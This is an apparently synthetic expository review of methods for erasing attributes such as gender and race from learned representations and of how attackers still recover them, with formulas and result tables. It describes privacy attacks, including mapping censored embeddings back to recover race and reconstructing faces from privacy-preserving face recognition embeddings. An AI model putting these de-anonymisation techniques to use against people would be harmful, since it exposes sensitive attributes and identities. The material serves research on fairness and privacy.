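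The gap between adversary and attacker also appears well outside language. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. They wanted the representation to hide the animal's sex, the tissue, the laboratory platform and the data series, so that the predictor would work on data from other laboratories. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times in every training step and updated the encoder against it only twice. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, which suggested that the attributes had been hidden, but a plain logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered a considerable part of them. Recovery mostly declined as the researchers gave the adversary more weight, though not steadily.

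Paul and colleagues suggest two reasons why the hidden attributes could still be recovered. The adversary may have had too little capacity, or the attributes may be correlated with age, so that an encoder cannot remove them completely and still predict age well. The first reason seems weak, because their adversary was a deep network and the successful attacker was a linear classifier. A more likely explanation is that the adversary had not kept up with the encoder during training.

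### How much a score of 56% gives away

An attacker that is right 56% of the time may seem harmless, since guessing gives 50%. In terms of information, the leak is indeed small. If the two groups are equally large and a guess computed from $h$ is right with probability $p$, then $h$ and the group share at least

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of mutual information. For $p = 0.56$ this comes to about 0.01 bits per tweet, and for the 59.7% on unseen tweets to about 0.027. Both are minimums, because a better attacker might extract more.

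Leakage also varied widely from tweet to tweet. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times with different random starting points. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, roughly a tenth of the test set, and they were right about 776 of these, or 82%. Some contained telling spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", or a wish to be tan again. People who wrote such tweets were poorly protected.

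Weak evidence also adds up when a system sees many messages from the same person. Suppose an attacker guesses the author's group separately for each of 101 tweets and then takes the majority. If each guess is right with probability 0.56, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.56^k\, 0.44^{101-k} \approx 0.89$$

With 11 tweets, the figure is about 66%. At 59.7% per tweet, 101 tweets would be enough for about 98%.

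The result depends heavily on the idealised assumption that the attacker's mistakes are independent. They are likely to cluster by author, because someone whose style is untypical of their group will be misclassified repeatedly. Suppose the attacker is right about 70% of the tweets by half of the authors and 42% of the tweets by the other half. The average is still 56%, but the majority vote over 101 tweets is right for nearly all of the first half and only about 5% of the second, or 53% overall. Pooling the tweets is then slightly less accurate than using one.

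The published 56% doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth. Finding out would take an experiment that scores each author's tweets together instead of one at a time. Until someone runs one, a low score per message is weak evidence that a person who writes many messages is protected.

### Testing on people the attacker has not seen

The calculation also assumes that the attacker works as well on new authors as on the test set. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned this assumption for gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*.

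Barrett and colleagues were concerned that PAN16 has few users and many tweets from each, about 390 on average after balancing, so a random split puts the same people in both the training and test sets. If one man tweets constantly about a particular football club, the attacker can learn to label tweets about that club as male and classify his other tweets correctly without learning anything about men in general. They distinguish such sample-specific correlations from prevalent ones, such as the phrase "as a mother", which indicates gender almost anywhere, and from purely accidental ones.

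They trained the encoder and attackers on PAN16 again and tested the attackers on several other collections, all balanced so that chance is 50%.

| Test set | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Twitter, 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Twitter, crowd-labelled | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
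| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside PAN16, the attackers did little better than guessing, except on age in blogs, where they reached 55.1%. This was true even of encoders trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leakage came from correlations in one particular sample and would not bias the system's decisions about other people.

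The first row fits this conclusion less well. Barrett and colleagues kept every author in this test set out of the training data, yet without an adversary the attacker still reached 67.9% for age, higher than the 59.4% that Elazar and Goldberg had found. Memorised authors cannot explain this result. Luck may explain part of it, because the number of people in the test matters more than the number of tweets. If these authors tweeted as much as the average PAN16 user, the 10,000 test tweets came from only about 25 people, and a few unusual ones could shift the score by several points. Still, the evidence for failure on new collections is stronger than the evidence for failure on new authors.

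Barrett and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the gender clues the attackers had used. They selected the tweets that ten attackers had classified correctly and with the most confidence, and asked 28 people to rate the writer's gender for the top ones from 1 (certainly a man) to 9 (certainly a woman). Without adversarial training, the tweets by men averaged 4.68 and those by women 5.69. The difference was not significant, so the clues were evidently not obvious to people.

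These results show that an attacker's ability to recover gender and age on this test set does not imply that the encoder has learned signs of gender and age that hold for people in general. They do not challenge the finding that the attacker succeeded where the adversary failed, since both worked with the same data. Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as orthogonal to Elazar and Goldberg's main contribution, which was to show that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

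The results also do not show that $h$ is free of gender and age when the encoder reads blogs or hotel reviews, because Barrett and colleagues trained every attacker on PAN16. An attacker trained on representations of blogs, with labels for some of the bloggers, might find signs of gender specific to blogs. Anyone who wants to profile a population and can label part of it would train an attacker this way. The better test of privacy is therefore to train the attacker on some people from the new population and score it on others.

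Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and there are reasons to expect a different result. DIAL has about 21 tweets per user, so an attacker gains less from recognising individuals. Many people also share a dialect, which makes it a prevalent correlation in Barrett and colleagues' terms. The 59.7% on unseen tweets also suggests a different result, although Elazar and Goldberg do not say whether those tweets came from new users.

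Later studies have tried again to recover the race labels in DIAL, and earlier erasure methods have performed poorly. Akbari and colleagues tried ten attackers on each representation and kept the best score. On language-model representations adapted to the task, the best attacker still predicted race 12 points above chance for the mention task and 13 points above chance for the sentiment task after the most effective earlier method was applied. Their comparison included the method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, whose own probes had scored close to chance.

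Newer methods that don't use an adversary remove more of this information. Saillenfest and Lemberger lowered race accuracy on DIAL to between 54% and 57% by keeping only 15 dimensions, which left task accuracy about four or five points lower than keeping 75. Akbari and colleagues lowered race accuracy to 55% on DeepMoji's representations. On balanced data, this reduced sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%, but when one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, reaching 55% reduced sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

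## Gender in professional biographies after linear and nonlinear erasure

Biographies reveal more about gender than tweets do, because their writers can hardly avoid "he" and "she". Researchers compare most of the newer erasure methods on Bias in Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. The version in use today has 399,423 short biographies from the web, each labeled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. A system has to predict the profession from a representation that hides the gender.

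About 53.7% of the biographies describe men and roughly 30% describe professors, so these are the chance levels for predicting gender and profession. Researchers usually take $h$ from BERT, a language model that turns each biography into 768 numbers. Before erasure, Saillenfest and Lemberger's attacker predicted gender from these numbers with 99.4% accuracy, and their classifier predicted profession with 80.0% accuracy.

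The methods in this section change representations after the encoder has finished training. They require only $h$ and the gender labels, and they avoid the need to train an adversary alongside the encoder.

### Deleting one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which combines two older ideas. It removes directions by projection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, but learns them from labelled examples, as an adversary does, instead of using word pairs chosen by hand.

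1. Train a linear classifier to predict $a$ from $h$. Its weights form a vector $w$, with one weight for each number in $h$.
2. Subtract from every $h$ its component along $w$, which is $\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$. The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the results. If it does better than guessing the larger group, go back to step 2.

For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension. Each new $w$ is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection.

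Gender can be guarded across the whole dataset but still be predictable within one profession, such as nursing. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. This pushes $h$ towards invariance to gender within each profession.

One round is seldom enough, as a small example shows. Let $h$ consist of two numbers. The first averages $1$ for women and $-1$ for men, and the second averages $0$ for both. Within each group, both numbers are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second number alone cannot be used to predict gender, but it helps correct the first. If the second is high, the first is probably high for reasons unrelated to gender. The best linear classifier therefore uses the weights $(1,\,-0.8)$ and is correct about 95% of the time.

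INLP first removes the direction $(1,\,-0.8)$. A new linear classifier can still predict gender with 68% accuracy from the remaining mixture, $0.8\,h_1 + h_2$. A second round removes this mixture too, leaving nothing. Removing only $h_1$ would have reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50% and left $h_2$ intact.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, criticise probe-based removal for this kind of mistake. Even in a set-up they designed to favour the probe, the probe gave some weight to features other than the attribute's, and INLP then deletes part of those features too. In the example, the second number might have been a useful sign of someone's profession.

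Correlated features cause a related problem. If more women than men in the data are nurses, a gender classifier will give weight to signs of nursing. Deleting those signs may be necessary to hide gender. But if profession accuracy then falls, the drop is poor evidence that the profession classifier used gender, because the deletion also removed information about the job.

Comparisons with later methods suggest that much of INLP's damage is avoidable. On word embeddings, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* compared 35 rounds of INLP with one projection along the difference between the group means. The single projection guarded gender against linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on WEAT, but most of its effects appeared after gender was already linearly guarded, so the researchers doubt that the extra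 rounds removed a subtler form of bias.

*LEACE* reports a larger difference for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in BERT's representations. INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, but a classifier still did better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

### The smallest change that defeats linear attackers

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the best projection directly. Their method, R-LACE, fixes the number of dimensions to delete and treats the task as a game between a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a projection $P$:

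$$\min_{w}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_n L\big(w\cdot P h_n,\; a_n\big)$$

R-LACE trains a classifier $w$ to minimize the loss and a projection $P$ to maximize it. This resembles adversarial training, except that the projection can hide the attribute only by deleting directions. The search is awkward because a mixture of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes the mixtures, alternating steps for $w$ and $P$.

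If the predictor is an ordinary linear regression, an exact solution to the game is to delete the direction in which $h$ covaries with $a$. For two groups, this direction is the difference between the group means. In the example above, it is the direction of the first number, while INLP started with $(1,\,-0.8)$. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that INLP may delete more dimensions than necessary.

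*LEACE* extends this result to classification by proving that an attribute is linearly guarded exactly when the mean of $h$ is the same in every group.

Suppose first that the groups have the same mean. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's mean. If the loss is convex, the average loss over a group's scores is at least the loss at their average. The classifier therefore does no better than one that ignores $h$ and gives everyone the score of the common mean.

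Now suppose that the means differ. Adding a very small weight along their difference to the best predictor that ignores $h$ lowers cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. A linear classifier can therefore do better than ignoring $h$, so the attribute is not linearly guarded.

Many linear changes make the means coincide. LEACE chooses the one that moves the representations least, measured by mean squared distance:

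$$h' = h - W^{+}\,Q\,W\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all representations. The matrix $W$ "whitens" them, which means that it rescales and rotates them until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. $Q$ picks out the part that covaries with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. For two groups whose means differ by $\delta$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

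$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

In the example with two numbers and equal-sized groups, LEACE replaces the first number with $0.8\,h_2$, its best linear estimate from the second number, while an ordinary projection sets it to zero. Both methods make the group means equal, but the mean squared change is 1.36 with LEACE and 2 with the ordinary projection.

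On the biographies, LEACE reduced linear attackers' accuracy at predicting gender to chance with a small change to BERT's representations. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. A linear classifier predicted profession correctly for 77.3% of the biographies after erasure, compared with 79.3% before.

The classifier also treated men and women more equally. For each of the 28 professions, *LEACE* subtracts the share of men classified correctly from the share of women classified correctly, then takes the root mean square of the differences. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

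### Equal means, different groups

Groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart, as the four clusters in the first section showed. In an exact version of that example, $h$ consists of two independent numbers, each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $a$ is the sign of their product. Women are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and men are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$.

Both groups have mean $(0,0)$. Logistic regression gives both numbers a weight of zero and assigns everyone a probability of 50%, so a linear attacker trained this way does no better than chance. A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four points correctly, but minimising the logistic loss does not lead to it. A nonlinear attacker that multiplies the two numbers is always right. LEACE would leave this representation unchanged because the group means are already equal.

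Real embeddings have the same weakness, but it is milder. Thirty-five rounds of INLP on GloVe reduced a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the gender association of words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they designed INLP to guard only against linear classifiers.

They nevertheless thought that linear guarding would be enough for fair decisions. The last layer of a neural network is linear, so it should be unable to use gender if gender is linearly guarded in its input. Later work by Ravfogel and colleagues on log-linear guardedness, described in the first section, supports this reasoning only for yes-or-no decisions.

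Bias in Bios has 28 professions, and equal means guarantee only that each profession's score has the same average for men and women. The highest-scoring profession can still depend on gender. With the four points, the scores $h_1+h_2$, $h_1-h_2$, $-h_1+h_2$ and $-h_1-h_2$ all average zero in both groups, but the highest is always the first or last for women and the second or third for men.

This may be one reason why the gap partly returned when *LEACE* refitted its classifier. Another possible reason is that LEACE equalises the means over all professions together, while the gap compares men and women who hold the same job. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

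### Why kernels were not enough

One remedy is to give the linear method more features. If these include the product $h_1h_2$, the two groups in the last example have different means, and erasure can remove the difference. Kernel methods make this practical. A kernel is a function that computes the similarity of two representations as if someone had first expanded each into a much longer list of features, such as all products of two of its numbers. A kernel version of R-LACE appeared in 2022.

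The choice of kernel limits the protection. Suppose that $h$ has three numbers, each $1$ or $-1$ at random, and that $a$ is the sign of their product. Each number and each product of two numbers then has the same mean in both groups. An eraser whose kernel covers only these terms would find nothing to erase, but an attacker could always recover $a$ by multiplying all three numbers. *LEACE* reports that in practice, too, erasers fitted with one kernel do not transfer well to other kernels.

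Even kernels that cover products of every order do not stop every attacker. Akbari and colleagues explain that kernelised erasure expands the representations and then erases linearly in the expanded space. This stops attackers that are linear in that space, but an attacker can apply a further nonlinear function to the erased features. Linear erasure would produce full independence only if the expanded features were approximately normally distributed.

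*LEACE* conjectured in 2023 that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear attacker without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, $h$ could contain gender in encrypted form, and the paper suggested that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it. Later methods do not refute this conjecture, because they only have to erase gender from the representations that real encoders produce, which is probably much easier than erasing it from encrypted ones.

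### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger reversed the order of the two steps. Their density-matching method first projects $h$ onto a smaller number of dimensions and then uses a kernel to check whether the projected groups still differ. The check compares average similarities. If $z$ and $z'$ are the projected representations of two random women, and $v$ and $v'$ those of two random men, the squared difference between the groups is

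$$\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,v)$$

With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity $k$ falls off with distance along a bell curve, this quantity is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Training adjusts the projection to minimize this quantity.

The four points from before show what the measure can detect. Let the similarity of two representations be $k = e^{-d^2/4}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. Two random women are at the same point half the time and at opposite corners otherwise, so their average similarity is 0.57. The same holds for two men. A woman and a man are always at neighbouring corners, with a similarity of 0.37. The measure is therefore about 0.40, although the mean representations of women and men are the same. If the projection keeps only the first number, all three averages become 0.68 and the measure falls to zero, because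 that number is independent of gender.

Density matching alone can leave a difference between the groups' means that a linear attacker could use. Saillenfest and Lemberger therefore apply a version of LEACE first. With LEACE and 150 dimensions left, gender accuracy on the biographies was 55.9% and profession accuracy was 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, both were 54.1%.

A user who cares more about fairer predictions than about hiding gender can stop removing dimensions earlier. With 350 dimensions left, profession accuracy was 72.7%, and the gap between men and women in the same profession fell from 0.156 to 0.104.

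The method is limited because it can only delete dimensions. If an encoder has spread gender nonlinearly over many dimensions, the projection has to delete most of them.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues replaced the projection with a small neural network that maps $h$ to a new representation. Their method, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how much gender information remains. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. HSIC sums squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions of the two quantities, and for suitable kernels it is zero only if they are independent.

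HSIC also avoids the problem of an adversary that falls behind the encoder. It is computed directly from the data, so training always penalizes the current dependence.

Erasure proceeds in rounds, and each round has two steps.

- The network trains briefly to lower the HSIC between its output and gender. At the same time, it tries to keep a high HSIC with the original representation, with the result of the previous round and, if labels are available, with the profession.
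- A second calculation looks for functions of the output that are uncorrelated with gender and strongly related to the things worth keeping. The values of these functions are the input to the next round.

Erasing gradually seems to matter. When Akbari and colleagues tried to erase gender in one step, using a network with one or four hidden layers, the accuracy of predicting both gender and profession fell for a while and then oscillated, and gender was not fully erased.

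After the full Obliviator procedure, the best of ten attackers predicted gender with accuracy close to chance. The most effective earlier method that was tested left accuracy 8 points above chance on ordinary BERT representations and 14 points above chance on representations from BERT adapted to the profession task. Obliviator took longest to remove the last few points. In one set of runs, it took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

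Obliviator also made profession predictions fairer than LEACE had. The gap between men and women in the same profession fell from 0.157 to 0.046. However, later measurements show that erasure substantially reduced accuracy, especially without profession labels.

### Erasing gender by supplying it separately

Simai and colleagues trained a conditional autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder $e$ turns $h$ into an erased representation $z = e(h)$ of 512 numbers. A decoder $d$ then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ *and the person's gender*. Because the decoder receives gender separately, $z$ does not need to contain it. The training loss is

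$$\lVert h - d(z,a)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,a)$$

averaged over the training data. The first term rewards keeping everything that the decoder needs, and the second penalises any dependence on gender. Nothing in the loss refers to profession.

Simai and colleagues use HSIC only for removal. They argue that it poorly measures what a representation preserves, which may explain why Obliviator loses so much information about professions. Multiplying every number in $z$ by 0.001 loses no information, since the change can be reversed. But with a fixed kernel, it reduces the HSIC between $z$ and $h$ almost to zero. Obliviator rescales its representations, which helps in this case but does not make HSIC equivalent to a measure of preserved information.

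The table compares the nonlinear methods on BERT's representations. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that remove an attribute by spreading out the representations within each group.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
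| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

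Small differences between the two sets of figures mean little because the attackers differed. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard small network and averaged its scores over five runs. Simai and colleagues set a harder test by using a network with five hidden layers, training it three times and keeping the highest score. But they also ran each erasure method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off.

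The results depend on the choice of measure too. Saillenfest and Lemberger also estimated how much effort an attacker needs to learn gender from the erased representations, and by this measure FaRM and KRaM did better than density matching.

The autoencoder's 13-point advantage over Obliviator is too large for such details to explain easily, and it recurs with other encoders. On representations from the language model DeepSeek, the autoencoder had 76% profession accuracy and 57% gender accuracy, while the two versions of Obliviator had roughly 50% to 70% profession accuracy. On a small Llama model, the autoencoder kept 81% profession accuracy, but gender accuracy was still 63%, well above chance.

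Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator, when given profession labels, fully erased gender from DeepSeek representations with what they considered a mild loss of accuracy. They inferred that the size of this loss depends on how a particular encoder has entangled gender and profession, and not necessarily on a real-world link between the two. The autoencoder's results partly support this, since it lost less accuracy on the same representations. Some loss is unavoidable, though, because gender and profession are correlated.

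A gender accuracy of 56% is also less worrying here than in the case of tweets, because most people have only one professional biography.

### What the autoencoder's guarantee requires

Simai and colleagues accompany their method with a theorem about "perfect nonlinear guardedness". They assume that each representation is $h = f(u,a)$, where $a$ is the attribute, $u$ is everything else, and $f$ is a fixed function that gives different representations for different pairs of $u$ and $a$. The theorem has three further conditions.

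- The rest of the content, $u$, is independent of the attribute.
- The decoder rebuilds $h$ from $z$ and $a$ without error.
- The erased representation $z$ is independent of $a$ in the whole population, and not merely in the training sample.

Under these conditions, no attacker of any kind can predict $a$ from $z$, and $z$ contains at least as much information about $h$ as any other representation that is computed from $h$ and independent of $a$.

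The first half of this conclusion follows directly from the third condition, because independence *means* that no attacker can succeed. The theorem's real contribution is the second half. Write $I$ for mutual information and $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a quantity. Since $z$ is computed from $h$, knowing $a$ as well as $h$ adds nothing about $z$, and therefore

$$I(h;z) = I(h,a;z) = I(a;z) + I(h;z\mid a) = I(a;z) + H(h\mid a) - H(h\mid z,a)$$

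When $z$ is independent of $a$, $I(a;z)$ is zero. When a decoder can recover $h$ perfectly from $z$ and $a$, $H(h\mid z,a)$ is also zero. This leaves $H(h\mid a)$, the uncertainty about $h$ once the attribute is known. No independent representation can contain more information than this, because $H(h\mid z,a)$ is never negative.

The four points satisfy all the conditions. The encoder can keep the first number and drop the second, so that $z = h_1$. The decoder can then multiply $z$ by $a$ to get the second number and rebuild $h$ perfectly. The original representation had two bits of information, one of which was the attribute, and the erased representation keeps the other.

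Real biographies violate the first condition because profession, which is part of the rest of the content, is not independent of gender. Simai and colleagues studied such violations with artificial data, in which the attribute had four values and depended on one of three hidden numbers. Attackers stayed at chance no matter how strong this dependence was. As the dependence grew stronger, the number tied to the attribute became gradually harder to recover from $z$, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable. A good method should behave this way, but the result comes from data with a simple structure that the researchers chose.

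Simai and colleagues prove a second result for imperfect decoders. If the rebuilding error is small, and small changes in $h$ never correspond to large changes in $u$, then $z$ preserves $u$ almost completely. The result does not limit how much an attacker can learn about gender.

Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training does not guarantee any of the conditions. It minimises an estimate of HSIC on a finite sample and, like most neural network training, can stop at a suboptimal solution. The theorem therefore describes an ideal representation but does not show that the method finds it.

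They used a permutation test on the tweets from DIAL to check how close $z$ and race were to being independent. The test compares the measured HSIC between $z$ and race with the values from shuffling the race labels 500 times. It rejects independence if the measured value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. When $z$ and race are independent, the test should wrongly reject independence in about one sample out of 20.

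With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never rejected independence in 20 attempts. With 2,000 tweets, it rejected independence four times. With 5,000, it did so 13 times for the mention task and 10 times for the sentiment task. The erased representations therefore still depend on race, but so weakly that detecting the dependence takes thousands of examples. Simai and colleagues did not report this test for the biographies, where the most successful of three additional types of attacker predicted gender with 56.8% accuracy, about three points above chance.

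## Race, gender and identity in face images

The researchers who worked on biographies set out to hide gender and had a gender label for every person. Developers don't always know which attributes to hide or have labels for them, and experiments on face images show what leaks in those cases. Face recognition adds a harder problem, because a representation that identifies a person will almost inevitably contain information about their gender.

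### Race in the representation of a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov trained a small image network to tell men from women in UTKFace, a collection of about 23,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. Gender and race are almost uncorrelated there, so recognising race would hardly help with the task. They then trained an attacker to predict race from $h$, taken from the last layer before the decision. The attacker was correct for 62.2% of new faces, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race.

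A network trained for a simple task also learns to recognise attributes that are not part of the task and may be sensitive, which Song and Shmatikov call overlearning.

Song and Shmatikov looked for the cause in the early layers. A network trained to predict gender and another trained to predict race had very similar early layers from soon after training began. Features this general can serve both tasks. They also conjecture that more varied data lead to more general features. A gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting state than one trained on as many photographs of 50 people. This is weak support for the conjecture, because the distance does not measure what the network learned.

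They tried to remove race by adversarial training and by a method called information-theoretic censoring, which has a single objective and no adversary:

$$\max\; I(h;y) - \beta\, I(h;x) - \lambda\, I(h;a)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $\beta$ sets the pressure to forget the image in general, and $\lambda$ sets the pressure to forget race. The last term is intractable, but because the encoder computes $h$ from $x$ alone,

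$$I(h;a) = I(h;x) - I(h;x\mid a)$$

The encoder can therefore reduce the information about race by keeping less of the image, as long as it favours details that a person's race doesn't reveal. Training a decoder to rebuild the image from $h$ and the race label encourages the encoder to keep those details, much as in Simai and colleagues' autoencoder for biographies.

| UTKFace | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy | Race accuracy after mapping back |
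|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 52.3% | 42.5% | – |
| No removal | 90.4% | 62.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | 90.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Information-theoretic censoring | 88.2% | 53.3% | 54.3% |

Both methods removed a little under half of the leakage, measured as accuracy above guessing. Adversarial training barely harmed the gender classifier, but much of its apparent success disappeared when Song and Shmatikov changed the attack.

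### Mapping back to an uncensored representation

The last column of the table shows the results of the new attack. Song and Shmatikov assume that the attacker has some labelled face images and can run them through the encoder.

1. The attacker trains a separate network to predict race directly from these images. Its internal representation makes race easy to read.
2. The attacker now has two representations of every image, a censored one from the encoder and an uncensored one from the new network. A one-layer map learns to turn the first into an approximation of the second.
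3. A classifier learns to predict race from the output of the map. To attack a new person, it needs only that person's censored representation.

This restored about two thirds of the accuracy that adversarial training had removed. The map cannot have added any information about race, by the data-processing inequality, so the information was already in $h$ and the ordinary attacker had failed to use it. The 53.3% figure therefore understated the leakage. The map probably helps because it learns from a whole vector of target values for each image, while an ordinary attacker gets only a race label. It also gives the attacker an extra layer, and Song and Shmatikov do not report testing that layer without the uncensored targets, so some of the gain may come from having a larger attacker.

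The map recovered less from representations censored with the information-theoretic method. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the method pushing the model to discard information about the image in general.

Privacy-preserving face recognition systems disguise a face on the user's device so that a server can check who it is without seeing it. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attacks these systems by training a network to turn the disguised face into a standard face embedding, from which an image generator produces a new portrait. Face++, a commercial verification service, accepted between 81.0% and 99.4% of the portraits as the original person, depending on which system had disguised the face. Age, gender and skin colour also remained visible.

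Two of the three systems had seemed safe because a standard reconstruction network could not recover the faces. Guo and colleagues found that this network had been poorly trained. Face++ accepted fewer than 1% of the network's reconstructions with the original training procedure, but more than 99% after they added normalisation layers and changed the optimiser.

### Attributes that are missing from the training data

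Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on White, Black, Asian and Indian faces. Attackers predicted race from the classifiers' representations with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as when the classifiers were trained on all the races.

A network trained only on White faces learns features that help to tell men from women and also happen to vary between races, but it cannot learn race as a category. Song and Shmatikov do not report how well an attacker would do on an untrained network of the same design, so it is unclear how much of the 62%, if any, is due to training. This matters for the claim that the network "learns" race, but the person's race leaks either way.

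If every training face is White, none of the removal methods described so far can remove information about race. The adversary can output "White" for any $h$, so its loss doesn't depend on $h$ and the encoder receives no gradient from it. Projection needs a difference between the averages of at least two groups, and here there is only one. HSIC is always zero when everyone has the same label, so minimising it removes nothing.

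Song and Shmatikov conclude that known methods for removing attributes need a "blacklist" of attributes and training examples of each. A developer who worries about race can collect faces of several races, as the attacker did. But the developer can't do this for an attribute that nobody has thought of yet, and an attacker can choose the attribute later.

### Stronger censoring and other data

Giving the adversary more weight did not stop the leakage. On UTKFace it made race easier to predict, perhaps because the adversary's part of the objective overwhelmed the rest of the training. With information-theoretic censoring, a larger $\beta$ reduced leakage but could stop the network from learning its task. A larger $\lambda$ stopped it from learning gender without making race harder to predict. Song and Shmatikov attribute this to the decoder's term, which rewards keeping information about the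 image and came to dominate the objective.

They ran the same tests on other data. The table gives the attacker's accuracy.

| Task | Attribute | Guessing | No removal | Adversarial training | Information-theoretic censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's risk of death, from medical records | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
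| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | – |
| Score of a Yelp review | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | – |
| Identity of a person in a photo | Whether two heads are from the same photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

Adversarial training almost completely hid whether two heads came from the same photo, but accuracy at identifying people fell from 77.3% to 52.0%. On tweets, it lowered the accuracy of age prediction from 76.2% to 58.0% and still left most of the leakage.

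In the scene test, information-theoretic censoring reduced the attacker's accuracy to close to chance, while accuracy on the indoor–outdoor task fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. After mapping the censored representations back to uncensored ones, the attacker still reached only 3.1%. This result doesn't fit Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that censoring cannot suppress overlearned information. Removal can therefore work when the attribute is specified in advance, although it failed in most of these tests.

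An attacker who has the network itself can also build a new classifier on its earlier layers, because developers usually censor only the last one. Song and Shmatikov tried censoring the earlier layers of a gender classifier. This made those layers less useful for identifying people, but censoring the first layer at the highest strength tested reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to chance.

### What the task label already reveals

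Some of the leakage may come from the task label alone. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call this fundamental leakage. They measure it with an attacker that sees only the label, then check how much better an attacker does with both the label and the representation $h$.

Race in UTKFace is a clear case of overlearning, because knowing a person's gender barely helps predict their race. In FaceScrub, another face dataset, attackers used a gender classifier's representation to identify the right person among 500 candidates 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% by guessing. Song and Shmatikov list a correlation near zero between identity and gender in FaceScrub, but by the usual formula it should be 1, since a person's identity determines the gender label. An attacker who knows the gender can rule out everyone of the other gender,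 but a label with two values can at most double the accuracy of guessing, here to 2.8%. Nearly all of the 33.7% therefore goes beyond what the task requires.

Stadler and colleagues tested 12 attributes in about 13,000 face photographs with labels such as "smiling", "attractive" and "male". They trained networks to predict one attribute at a time and tried to infer the others. In these photographs, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a system that only reports whether a face is attractive also reveals something about gender.

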